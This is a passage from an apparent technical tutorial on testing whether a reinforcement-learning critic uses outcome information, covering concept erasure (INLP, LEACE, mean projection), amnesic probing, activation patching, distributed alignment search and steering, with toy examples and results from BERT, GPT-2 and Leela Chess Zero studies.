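where a = Σ⁻¹c and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activity. The vector a is the direction of an unpenalised least-squares probe. LEACE measures the outcome along this probe direction and subtracts it along the difference in means. Mean projection uses c for both steps, and a round of INLP with the same probe uses a for both.

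In the example, the vector a points along (1, 0), so LEACE subtracts (z, 0.8z) and leaves (0, 0.6e). The value becomes 6 + 1.2e, losing exactly 1.6z and keeping all of the noise. *LEACE* proves that, of all edits that erase the label using a linear map and a constant, this one makes the smallest average squared change. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction of the whitened activity when the label is yes or no.

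The method also has a version for continuous labels, such as the chance of reaching the coin, with a guarantee for least-squares probes. Another version uses each state's true label during the edit and changes the activity even less. It is a poor fit for critics in games of chance, because it would subtract an amount based on the actual outcome and so add information about the episode's luck to activity that could not have contained it.

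None of these guarantees covers every way of reading the outcome from the activity. Suppose that after erasure all key states have activity 0 along some direction, while two-thirds of coin states have +1 and one-third have −2. Both groups average 0, so a probe trained with logistic loss learns nothing. But a coin state still ranks above a key state two times out of three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also notes that the guarantee doesn't cover ranking scores. A threshold at 0.5 would classify 83% of states correctly if the outcomes were equally common, and a later layer that computed the absolute value would separate the outcomes perfectly.

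### Amnesic probing and its two controls

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a piece of information by erasing it and measuring how the model's predictions change. Elazar and colleagues applied it to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They chose six labels: a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence (its dependency label), its part of speech in fine and coarse versions, its named-entity type, and whether it starts or ends a phrase. They erased each label from the last hidden layer with INLP and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment the word was visible in the input, so the unedited model scored about 94%.

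Each result was compared with two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, to measure the damage from deleting that much activity of any kind. The second gave the label back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can account for the damage; otherwise, the eraser has removed other information too.

| Label | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) | After giving the label back (%) |
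|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Probes detected phrase starts and ends far more accurately than guessing, which would be right 59% of the time, but erasing that information slightly improved word prediction. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was about 0.09, but it was based on only six labels, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The phrase results are therefore more persuasive.

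The random-direction control is less informative when INLP removes most of a layer's directions. To erase dependency labels, INLP removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden layer. Removing that many random directions did almost as much damage, so the fall to 7.1% is weak evidence about dependency labels in particular.

The importance of a label also depended on the input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, erasing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%. Erasing the coarse part of speech lowered it from 78.0% to 4.3% for conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. An average over all of a critic's states could hide similar differences, such as those between early and late states in an episode.

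With a critic, a fair label-back control also retrains the unedited network, because retraining alone can improve performance. Several of BERT's scores after the label was restored were higher than its original 94%. A more serious problem is that the control can't establish that the critic used the outcome. In the two-number example, LEACE leaves 0.6e, and restoring z lets a new value head compute 6 + 1.6z + 2(0.6e), which equals 6 + 2d. These are exactly the original values, even though the original critic never read z. After two rounds of INLP, e is gone, so the best a new head can compute is 6 + 1.6z, and the control correctly detects that INLP removed too much.

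Removing a random direction is a weak control when the eraser removes only one direction. In a layer with 256 units, a random direction contains on average 1/256 (0.4%) of the activity's variance, so removing almost any direction that matters to the critic will have a larger effect. A stricter control uses edits that change the activity by the same average amount as the erasure.

### Erased labels can come back

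Elazar and colleagues also erased labels from BERT's earlier layers and trained new probes on every layer after the edit. When the words were visible, erasing the coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers reduced the probes' accuracy by only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points, compared with 16.6 to 46.4 points for the upper layers.

If a later layer receives input only from the edited layer, it can't contain information about the outcome that the edited layer lacks. A probe that decodes the outcome from the later layer therefore shows that the outcome survived the edit in a form that linear probes missed, as in the absolute-value example. Networks with other inputs may recompute the outcome after the edit. A language model can draw on neighbouring words, and a recurrent critic, which carries hidden activity from one step to the next, receives a new observation at each step.

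An unchanged output can therefore be misleading. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested amnesic probing in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, using a task where they knew which features mattered. Language models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and two features of each sentence pair together determined the answer. In a model with 79.8% accuracy, erasing either feature with INLP changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and erasing their combination changed it by 0.3.

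Rozanova and colleagues then erased the correct answer. A probe's accuracy at reading it fell by 37.5 points, but the model's own accuracy fell by only 1.6. Another model's accuracy fell by 16.5 points. The results from two of the remaining models are uninformative because INLP barely changed what a probe could read from them. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that INLP removed too few directions from very redundant activity. They got clearer results from the reverse operation, which keeps only the directions that the probes select and removes everything else. They also found that results with random directions varied widely from one draw to the next, so a single random control can be misleading.

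### Probes that remove the wrong features

Erasure can also have an effect when it should have none. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely on correlated features even when the label's own features already give it perfect accuracy. This can happen because some probes, including the support vector machines that Elazar and colleagues used, maximise the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. A correlated feature can increase that distance.

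This happens in the example if the noise e can only be +1 or −1. There are then four possible hidden states: (1, 1.4), (1, 0.2), (−1, −0.2) and (−1, −1.4). A probe along (1, 0) separates the outcomes with a margin of 1. Tilting it to (1, 0.2) raises the margin to 1.02, so a support vector machine chooses the tilted direction. Removing that direction changes the critic's output to

V = 6 + 1.92d − 0.38z

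The edit was supposed to remove the outcome, but it mixed z into the distance coordinate, so a critic that previously ignored the outcome now depends on it.

Kumar and colleagues tested for the same failure in classifiers that they had trained not to use a given concept. Correct erasure of the concept should not affect such a classifier. In one synthetic task, the classifier detected number words, and the concept to erase was sentence length. INLP eventually reduced its accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing, and did so faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated. On a dataset of sentence pairs, where the concept was the presence of negation, accuracy fell to the level of guessing at every correlation except zero.

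Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. When the two labels agreed in 80% of the synthetic examples, accuracy began to fall around the seventh round. By then, changing the sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any erasure. Under amnesic probing, the fall in accuracy would have counted as evidence that the classifier used length.

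### The choice of eraser changes the result

LEACE and mean projection reduce this damage considerably. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three erasers. The table gives word accuracy after erasure and, in brackets, after removing the same number of random directions. The unedited model scored 94.1%.

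| Label | INLP (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For fine part of speech, erasure lowered performance by about 80 points with INLP, 29 with mean projection and 23 with LEACE. INLP removed 765 directions and did less damage than random removal, so the control gave no evidence that the label mattered. The other two methods removed 45 directions each, and removing 45 random directions had almost no effect. In the original experiment, INLP removed 585 directions and did more damage than random removal. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference largely to random factors such as the probes' starting weights, which affect how many rounds INLP needs.

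When they gave the labels back, accuracy rose to between 96.6% and 96.8% with mean projection and LEACE, while with INLP it ranged from 87.1% to 96.6%. They recommend starting with mean projection, because it needs less computation, and adding LEACE if the controls reveal a problem. The evidence comes from one language model, three grammatical labels and mostly single runs, and outcome information in a critic may behave differently. Both methods need only averages and covariances, so there is little reason not to run both.

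The eraser can also change which layer appears to matter. *LEACE* reports a similar experiment on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict the tags better than chance, while LEACE removed only 17. The paper then used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of several larger models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. A cruder method, equivalent to mean projection when the labels are yes-no, raised it to 3.24, and random erasure left it at 0.69. With only the cruder method, the researchers would have greatly overestimated how much the model relied on parts of speech.

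### One critic, several verdicts

A language model's accuracy changes only when its top choice changes, so small disturbances often leave it the same. A critic outputs a number, which nearly any edit will change. The useful measurements are therefore how much of the value gap between outcomes an edit removes, and how much it changes the value in ways unrelated to the outcome. The table reports both for the distance critic and for a second critic that does use the outcome, computing V = 6 + 1.6z.

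| Edit | Hidden state afterwards | Distance critic | Outcome critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (z, d) | 6 + 2d | 6 + 1.6z |
| Remove the first probe direction | (0, d) | 6 + 2d | 6 |
| LEACE | (0, 0.6e) | 6 + 1.2e | 6 |
| Mean projection | (−0.29e, 0.37e) | 6 + 0.73e | 6 − 0.47e |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 6 | 6 |

LEACE is the most precise of the complete erasers, but it subtracts exactly 1.6z from both critics' values in every state, so even a perfect match with the predicted value change could not tell the two critics apart. Removing only the first probe direction does distinguish them, but this depends on the example recording the outcome exactly in its own coordinate. If that coordinate also contained independent noise with a variance of 0.25, the least-squares probe would point along roughly (0.87, 0.49), and removing its direction would change the distance critic's values too.

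A better eraser would not show whether the critic uses the outcome information. If the value head is linear and the edit is in the layer just below it, giving coin and key states the same average activity also gives them the same average value, whatever the critic was using. The result is certain before the experiment. With nonlinear layers after the edit, some of the difference in value may survive a linear erasure. But an eraser that removed all the outcome information, both linear and nonlinear, would make the value independent of the outcome for any critic without another source of that information.

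This limits how much better erasers can help. In 2026, researchers had language-model agents invent new erasure algorithms, some of which beat LEACE against nonlinear probes while changing the activity no more than LEACE did. With such an eraser, an unchanged value estimate is stronger evidence that the critic doesn't rely on the outcome information, because fewer traces of it remain for later layers to use. A change in the estimate would still be hard to interpret, since a stronger eraser must also remove more of whatever correlates with the outcome.

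Protecting the value signal during the edit is also not enough. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a linear eraser that preserves the activity's covariance with a chosen task label. If researchers chose d as that label, SPLINCE would turn d into about 1.67e, and the distance critic's value would become 6 + 3.33e. The outcome would still be gone, and the noise would be almost three times as large as before.

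A more promising approach is to erase the outcome only among states that match on the suspected correlate. Ravfogel and colleagues did something similar with biographies, training each round's gender probe on people from a single profession. Among states at the same distance d, the average activity of coin and key states differs by (2, 0). Erasing that difference leaves the distance critic's estimate at 6 + 2d and sets the outcome critic's to 6, so the test classifies both critics correctly. A probe can still infer the outcome from distance across the whole dataset, which is acceptable because the erasure is meant to preserve distance. But the researcher has to know that distance is the correlate, measure it, and find both outcomes at each distance. A correlate that nobody thought to measure would remain mixed with the outcome.

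### A procedure for a real critic

For a critic with a chosen outcome label, layer and predicted value change, the test could run as follows.

1. Divide the episodes into three sets by level. Use one set to fit the eraser, one to train new probes and one for the final measurements. The fitting set must be large, since the covariance matrix of a 256-unit layer has 32,896 distinct entries.
2. Fit LEACE and a mean-preserving version of mean projection. If a likely correlate such as distance is known, also fit an eraser on states that match on it.
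3. Apply each edit to the stored states, run the remaining layers and record the new values.
4. Train new linear probes on the edited activity. The original probe's failure is not enough, because removing (1, 0) defeats the first probe in the example but leaves the outcome 91% readable. Measure ranking as well as accuracy.
5. Train new nonlinear probes on the same activity, and train both kinds again at every later layer up to the value head.
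6. Repeat the value measurements with many random edits of the same average size, and with LEACE fitted to shuffled outcome labels.
7. Separate the value change into a part that follows the outcome and a remainder. In the example, the remainder is zero for LEACE, −0.47e for mean projection and −1.2e for two rounds of INLP.

If the outcome can be decoded again at a later layer, researchers can erase it there too. They should work forwards from the first edited layer and refit the eraser at each one, because every edit changes the activity that later layers receive. *LEACE* reports that this repeated erasure sometimes made the activity grow without limit, which it fixed by blending in some orthogonal projection, since that can't lengthen the activity vector. In a recurrent critic, researchers also have to apply the edit at every time step.

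An unchanged value estimate after erasure is evidence against the critic using the outcome only if the new probes, including nonlinear ones and those at later layers, also fail to decode it. If a nonlinear probe can still decode the outcome, the critic's own nonlinear layers may still be using it. If the value gap disappears while the remainder stays small, the critic depends on the outcome or on something that varies with it. Full erasure can't identify which of the two the critic uses, but erasure on matched states can rule out measured correlates.

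## Swapping the outcome information between two states

Erasure removes the outcome information from a critic, while activation patching replaces it with information about a different outcome. Patching therefore allows a more precise prediction. In the coin-and-key example, swapping the information between the two states should raise one value from 2.8 to 9.2 and lower the other from 9.2 to 2.8. Damage to the network could also change the values, but it is unlikely to raise one and lower the other by the right amount.

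### Running a patch

The edit needs two states: a recipient, whose value it changes, and a donor, which supplies the new activity.

1. Choose two states that differ in the expected outcome and in as little else as possible.
2. Run the critic on both, and store the two values and the donor's activity at the chosen layer.
3. Run the critic on the recipient again. When the computation reaches that layer, overwrite some of the activity with the donor's.
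4. Run the remaining layers and record the new value.
5. Exchange donor and recipient and repeat.

The first step needs the most care, because a patch can carry over any difference between the two states. The distance critic from the erasure example computes V = 6 + 2d and never uses the outcome. If the coin is near (d = 0.8) and the key is far away (d = −0.8), the values are 7.6 and 4.4. Copying all the activity from the coin state into the key state then raises the value by 3.2, just as it would if the critic used the outcome. If the two objects are equally far away, the distance critic gives both states the same value, so copying all the activity doesn't change it. The outcome critic, V = 6 + 1.6z, still gives 7.6 and 4.4 for that pair.

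Researchers can take matched pairs of states from episodes of the same level after the episodes begin to diverge, or build pairs by making a small change to the input.

The next choice is how much activity to copy. In a plain feed-forward critic, everything the value depends on passes through every layer, so patching a whole layer always produces the donor's value. This is a good test of the code, but it doesn't show whether the outcome information affects the value. The result is informative only if other connections bypass the patched layer.

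Many networks have separate activity for each location on a board or each word in a text, so researchers can patch one position at a time to find where the relevant information is. For language-model critics, the two texts may differ in length, so Nadaf's software for reward models copies activity only at the positions that both texts share.

The most selective option is to patch a subspace, which can be as small as one direction. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activity is

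h′ = h(recipient) + [v·h(donor) − v·h(recipient)] v

The recipient takes on the donor's activity along v and keeps its own activity orthogonal to v. When v is the probe direction, this edit comes closest to swapping only the decoded outcome, but it is also the easiest to misinterpret.

### Necessity, sufficiency and the share of the gap

A swap can test necessity or sufficiency, depending on its direction. Nadaf calls patching from a rejected answer into a preferred one "noising," which tests whether the original activity was necessary for the high score. The reverse patch, "denoising," tests whether the preferred answer's activity is sufficient to produce a high score. For a critic, copying key information into a coin state tests necessity, and the reverse tests sufficiency.

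The answers can differ when a critic stores the outcome twice. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are both +1 in coin states and −1 in key states, and the critic computes

V = 6 + 3.2 × max(z₁, z₂)

Patching only z₁ from a key state into a coin state leaves the value at 9.2, because z₂ is still +1. Patching only z₁ from a coin state into a key state raises the value from 2.8 to 9.2. So z₁ is sufficient for the high value but not necessary. If the critic took the minimum instead, z₁ would be necessary but not sufficient. Averaging the two directions would give 50% in both cases, so the average would not distinguish them.

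Researchers can express the effect as a share of the original value gap:

share = (patched value − recipient's value) / (donor's value − recipient's value)

If a patch raises a key state from 2.8 to 7.6, the share is 4.8/6.4, or 75%. The ratio becomes unstable when the two states have nearly the same value, so it is safer to average the changes and the gaps over many pairs before dividing. Even a perfect outcome swap can fall short of 100%. If the donor has an unrelated bonus worth 1.6, the gap is 8 and the outcome accounts for only 80% of it, so the change should also be compared with the predicted 6.4.

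*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) measures the share of a gain that patching transfers and the share it removes, although it patches between two versions of a language model rather than between two states. Reinforcement learning had improved the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. Copying the trained model's activity into the original model within an 8-dimensional subspace transferred 50% of that gain, and 16 dimensions transferred 60%. Copying the original model's activity into the trained model along a single direction removed 22% of the gain, less than the 8-dimensional patch did. The researchers fixed the number of dimensions, the layers and a comparison subspace before seeing any AIME results. Patching the chosen subspace lowered accuracy by 0.117 more than patching the comparison subspace. A test on a critic needs the same precaution,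 because if enough layers and subspaces are tried, one will probably give the desired share.

### Future moves in a chess network

The neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero has a policy head, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value head, which gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Both heads share a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used patching to test whether the network's choice of move depends on information about later moves.

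They started with 900,000 puzzles that each had one winning first move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not, because these were less likely to be solvable with simple rules of thumb.

For each puzzle, they built a matched position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They tried a few hundred such changes per position and kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% while lowering the small network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of a move's probability to the probability of all other moves. From the remaining changes, they chose the one that altered the small network's move probabilities least. This favours pairs that look alike to a weak player but have different best moves.

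They then copied the activity for one square at a time from the altered position into the original. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move (the player's second) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 other squares, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, averaged 0.55.

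This is strong evidence that the chosen move depends on activity at the third move's landing square, because the comparison is with the most influential other square rather than a typical one. The evidence applies to difficult puzzles that Leela solved. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

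*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found more variation by sorting puzzles by which moves share a landing square. In five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect when the third and fourth moves shared a square, and hardly any when the fourth and fifth did. A critic's states may need similar sorting, for example by whether another object blocks the path to the coin.

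Cruz also found that probes could decode the opponent's moves from the network's activity, but patching the landing squares of those moves gave no conclusive evidence that the choice of move depended on them. Cruz notes that patching one place at a time can miss effects spread over several.

A patch's effect may also depend on whether we measure move probabilities or value. Jenner and colleagues suggest that a patch removing the opponent's best reply might have little effect on the move probabilities because it doesn't make the player's first move any worse. But it should raise the position's value, since the player no longer faces the strongest defence.

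Both studies measured how patching changed the log odds of the correct move, not the value. Jenner and colleagues used the value head only to select pairs, discarding changes that improved the player's position too much. An effect on the chosen move doesn't establish an effect on the value, because a patch can make the network rank a different winning move first without changing its estimated chance of winning, or lower that estimate without changing the top-ranked move.

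Leela's two heads disagree in practice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied 8,648 puzzles in which intermediate layers favoured the right move but the final output did not. According to the paper's late-2026 revision, patching effects followed the same pattern as in solved puzzles but were somewhat smaller, and probes could still decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. This information affected the probability of the correct move, but learned preferences for safe play outweighed it in the final layers. Steering against those preferences recovered 71.7% of the puzzles.

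Sandmann and colleagues ran the value head on the position after each of the two moves, and it gave the correct move a higher chance of winning than the chosen one in 97.0% of these puzzles. This shows that the chosen move can be a poor guide to the network's values, but it doesn't identify the information behind the value estimates, because it only compares ordinary outputs.

A patching test of the value head could reuse much of this design. Researchers would copy the third move's square as before, then record the change in win probability minus loss probability. They would need to select pairs again, because a large change in the best move doesn't guarantee a large gap in value. The value head would probably also lose some information, since it reduces each square's 768 numbers to 32 before combining the squares.

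### A patch that creates its own effect

Swapping a subspace can change the output even when the network never uses the information in it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens. Suppose a critic has two hidden units. Unit a is +1 when the coin lies ahead and −1 when the key does, but no later layer uses it. Unit b is always 0. The critic computes

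V = 6 + 3b

so every state is worth 6. Now patch along (1, 1)/√2 from a coin state, (1, 0), into a key state, (−1, 0). The donor's activity along this direction is 1/√2 and the recipient's is −1/√2, a difference of √2. Adding √2 times the direction adds 1 to each unit and gives (0, 1). The value rises from 6 to 9, although it never depended on the outcome.

The direction combines unit a, which differs between the outcomes but cannot affect the value, with unit b, which can affect the value but never varies. The patch moves the activity by an amount that depends on the difference in a, and this also changes b. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like a's "causally disconnected" and one like b's "dormant".

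This case is easy to catch, because the donor was also worth 6 and there was no gap to transfer. It becomes harder to catch if the critic also uses something that correlates with the outcome. Suppose a and b belong to one block of the network, and a third unit c bypasses that block. Let c be +1 when the object ahead is near and −1 when it is far, with

V = 6 + 6.4b + 3.2c

In the first four rows of the table, the coin is near and the key is far, so the coin state is worth 9.2 and the key state 2.8. In the last row, both objects are near, so both states are worth 9.2 before the edit.

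| Edit to the key state | a | b | c | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2.8 |
| Patch along (1, 1)/√2 in the block | 0 | 1 | −1 | 9.2 |
| Patch the whole block | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2.8 |
| Patch b alone | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2.8 |
| Patch along (1, 1)/√2, both objects near | 0 | 1 | 1 | 15.6 |

The patch along (1, 1)/√2 changes the value by exactly the predicted 6.4, even though this critic uses only distance. Four checks show that this result is misleading. Copying the whole block has no effect, because b is 0 in both states. Removing the unused unit a from the direction leaves only b, and patching along b has no effect either. When the two states are matched on distance, the patch raises the value to 15.6, far above that of either state. Comparing the patched activity with ordinary activity also reveals the problem, because the patch sets b to 1, which never happens in a real state.

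Makelov and colleagues found this error in GPT-2 Small, a language model. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John give someone a bottle of milk, the model should predict "Mary" as the recipient. They searched for a single direction that encodes which name comes first, and measured the percentage by which patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% means the average preference is gone, and a larger reduction means it has reversed.

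They searched the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) and a feed-forward block that earlier research had found to contribute little to the task.

| Edit | Residual stream | Feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the learned direction | 140.7% | 46.7% |
| Patch it without its unused part | 127.5% | 13.5% |
| Patch all the activity there | 123.6% | −8% |

In the residual stream, all three edits had similar effects. In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the block's output weights cancel. Copying the whole block slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect cannot depend on anything the block had learned.

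### The reply and what it changes

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed a widely used method for finding such directions, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as discoveries about how networks distribute information. They also note that the patch in the feed-forward block changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A patch can remove a large share of a preference while hardly changing the behaviour. For example, reducing the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference.

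Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three patches of this size could together change the answer. The dispute matters less for a critic because its output is a number, and a shift of half a large value gap is a real change. The example of 0.505 is still a good reason not to report shares of tiny gaps.

Wu and colleagues also object to the test that removes the unused part of a direction. They apply it to a toy network whose three hidden units are (x, 0, x) and whose output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, but after they remove the part of its direction that the output weights cancel, patching along the remainder transfers only 20% of the effect, so the test would wrongly reject the third unit's direction.

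That 20% comes from leaving the remainder at its shortened length. The remainder transfers the whole effect if it is rescaled to length 1, but so does the rescaled remainder of the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, so the test still can't distinguish the two directions. This happens because the network has only one output, so removing every component that the output weights map to zero leaves just the direction of those weights. Patching along that direction always copies the donor's output.

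A linear value head has the same problem, so the test is of no use in the layer just below it. The test works better on an earlier block that other connections bypass, like the one containing a and b.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patches in the residual stream produced the expected name in about 70% of cases, and patches in the feed-forward block did so in 4%. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden units makes the misleading direction look like the real one. They use the boundaries between a network's components to decide which description is more natural.

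However, an effect from patching the dormant unit should not count as evidence that a critic uses its outcome information. The question is about the values the critic gives to ordinary states, and the dormant unit never changes in those states. Patching it shows only that the critic could respond to the outcome through that unit.

### Learning which subspace to swap

A probe finds the direction that best predicts the outcome, but later layers may use a different one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns a subspace from the effects of swapping its contents between two states. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. For a critic, it would work as follows.

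1. Write down the hypothesis as a formula, such as V = 2 + 8p, and use it to calculate the value that each pair should have after the swap.
2. Rotate the hidden activity of both states with the same matrix R.
3. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the recipient with the donor's, then rotate back.
4. Run the remaining layers and compare the value with the prediction.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the error, keeping the critic's own weights fixed, and repeat over many pairs.

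Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "yes" if their sum exceeds 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1), the units are about −0.34 and 0.94. Copying the first unit from (1, 1) changes it to 0.60, so the sum is 1.54 and the output stays "no". Undoing the rotation before the swap and reapplying it afterwards replaces the first input itself. The units then become 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the output correctly changes to "yes".

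In the DAS experiments, the network had to judge whether the objects in two pairs matched within both pairs or differed within both. DAS found subspaces for the two equality judgements, and swapping these subspaces produced the predicted answer in up to 100% of cases, compared with at most 73% for swapping groups of individual units. These figures are the best of three runs, scored on the data used for fitting, so they show what a search can achieve more than how well it generalises.

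Geiger and colleagues fixed the number of swapped coordinates before each search. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns this number, by giving each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form where the rotation can be any invertible transformation and a separate subspace holds activity that doesn't affect behaviour. Each extension makes the search more flexible, which increases the risk of finding an effect anywhere.

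Geiger and colleagues demonstrated the risk with untrained, random-weight networks that did no better than guessing on the equality task. With small hidden layers, DAS could not make the swaps work. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, more of the swaps gave the predicted answer, because the search had more random structure to choose from. Critics often have hidden layers with hundreds of units, so a successful search on a trained critic means little unless the same search is also run on an untrained critic of the same size.

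Learning a direction from too few examples causes a related problem. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair, such as one that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the donor's answer, and ask for many training pairs and separate test pairs. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, because Makelov and colleagues tested those directions on new names and sentences. For a critic, the test pairs should come from new levels.

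When the output is a value, DAS can find the direction that stores the value instead of the one that stores the outcome. If coin donors are always worth more than key recipients, copying the value can be enough to reduce the error to zero. The training pairs therefore need to include some for which copying the outcome and copying the value give different results, such as pairs in which only one state has an unrelated bonus.

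Even if swapping a subspace changes the critic's value estimates exactly as predicted, the subspace may not encode the outcome itself. Geiger and colleagues also studied a language model that judged whether one sentence followed from another when the two differed in a single word. Swapping one subspace changed the model's answers exactly as if the subspace encoded the relation between the two words. In a second search, they split that subspace into two parts, one for each word's identity, with up to 98% accuracy. The layer seemed to encode the identities of the two words, from which the relation can be computed, rather than the relation itself.

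A critic's layer might hold the positions of the agent, the coin and a wall, and later layers might use these to work out whether the agent will reach the coin. Swapping all three positions would then change the value as predicted, but it wouldn't show that this layer already represents the outcome. Researchers can test for this by learning a second rotation within the subspace and trying to swap each position separately.

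### Comparison edits

A successful swap is convincing only if other edits fail to produce the same result. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) gives a clear example from a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will change. The model had a hidden state of 192 numbers and predicted the paths of two colliding objects. Liu and Chen edited the hidden state once, to represent a different velocity for one object, and let the model predict the next 12 steps by itself. They measured the predicted path, not a value estimate.

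They restricted the edit to a four-dimensional subspace learned from 1,024 differences between matched hidden states. They compared it with no edit, a random edit of the same size, and an edit aimed at the wrong object. After finalizing the procedure, they applied it to three newly trained models. Two met every criterion and the third narrowly missed one. This result satisfied the rule they had set in advance. The random edits did not reach the target in any of the three models.

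The same procedure failed for edits to an object's position. The intended edit met the basic accuracy criterion in all three models tested, for shifts of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, which alone would have looked like a complete success. But making no edit and making random edits also met the criterion, and in every model the intended edit could not be distinguished from edits to the wrong object.

A language-model study, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), used two further controls. In one, the donor text followed the same rule as the usual donor but contained different words, so any remaining effect had to come from information that didn't depend on the particular words. In the other, the researchers patched the same number of randomly chosen components. They attributed the effect to the components under study only if the usual patch beat both controls.

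If the critic uses the outcome and the patch changes nothing else, we would expect these results from the comparisons on a key state worth 2.8.

| Edit to the key state | Predicted value |
|---|---|
| Copy the outcome from a matched coin state | 9.2 |
| Run the patching code but copy the state's own activity | 2.8 |
| Copy the outcome from a different key state | 2.8 |
| Make a random edit of the same size | No consistent change |
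| Copy what will happen to an object worth nothing | 2.8 |
| Copy the outcome from a coin state in another level | 9.2 |

The different key state should predict the key just as strongly, and all donors' outcomes should be equally certain. If copying from that key state also raises the value, the patch carries something other than the outcome. If random edits often raise the value by about 6.4, the critic is sensitive to any disturbance at that layer. If copying from a coin state raises the value only in states from the same level, the subspace may encode features of that level, and the swap is not evidence that the critic uses a general prediction of reaching the coin.

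## Steering the value along the probe direction

Steering can shift a state's activity along a chosen direction by any amount, whereas patching can only replace it with activity copied from a donor. Researchers can therefore raise the decoded probability of the coin outcome in small steps and check whether the critic's value estimate rises as predicted.

### Fixed and adaptive additions

The simplest edit adds the same vector to every state:

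h′ = h + αu

Here u is a direction of length 1 and α is the distance to move. If u points along the probe's weights w, each unit of α raises the probe's score, w·h, by the length of w. (The probe's constant is zero in these examples.)

The adaptive version moves each state only as far as it needs to go:

h′ = h + w max(0, α − w·h) / (w·w)

In this formula, α is a target score, not a distance. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* derives the formula as the smallest edit that raises the score to α.

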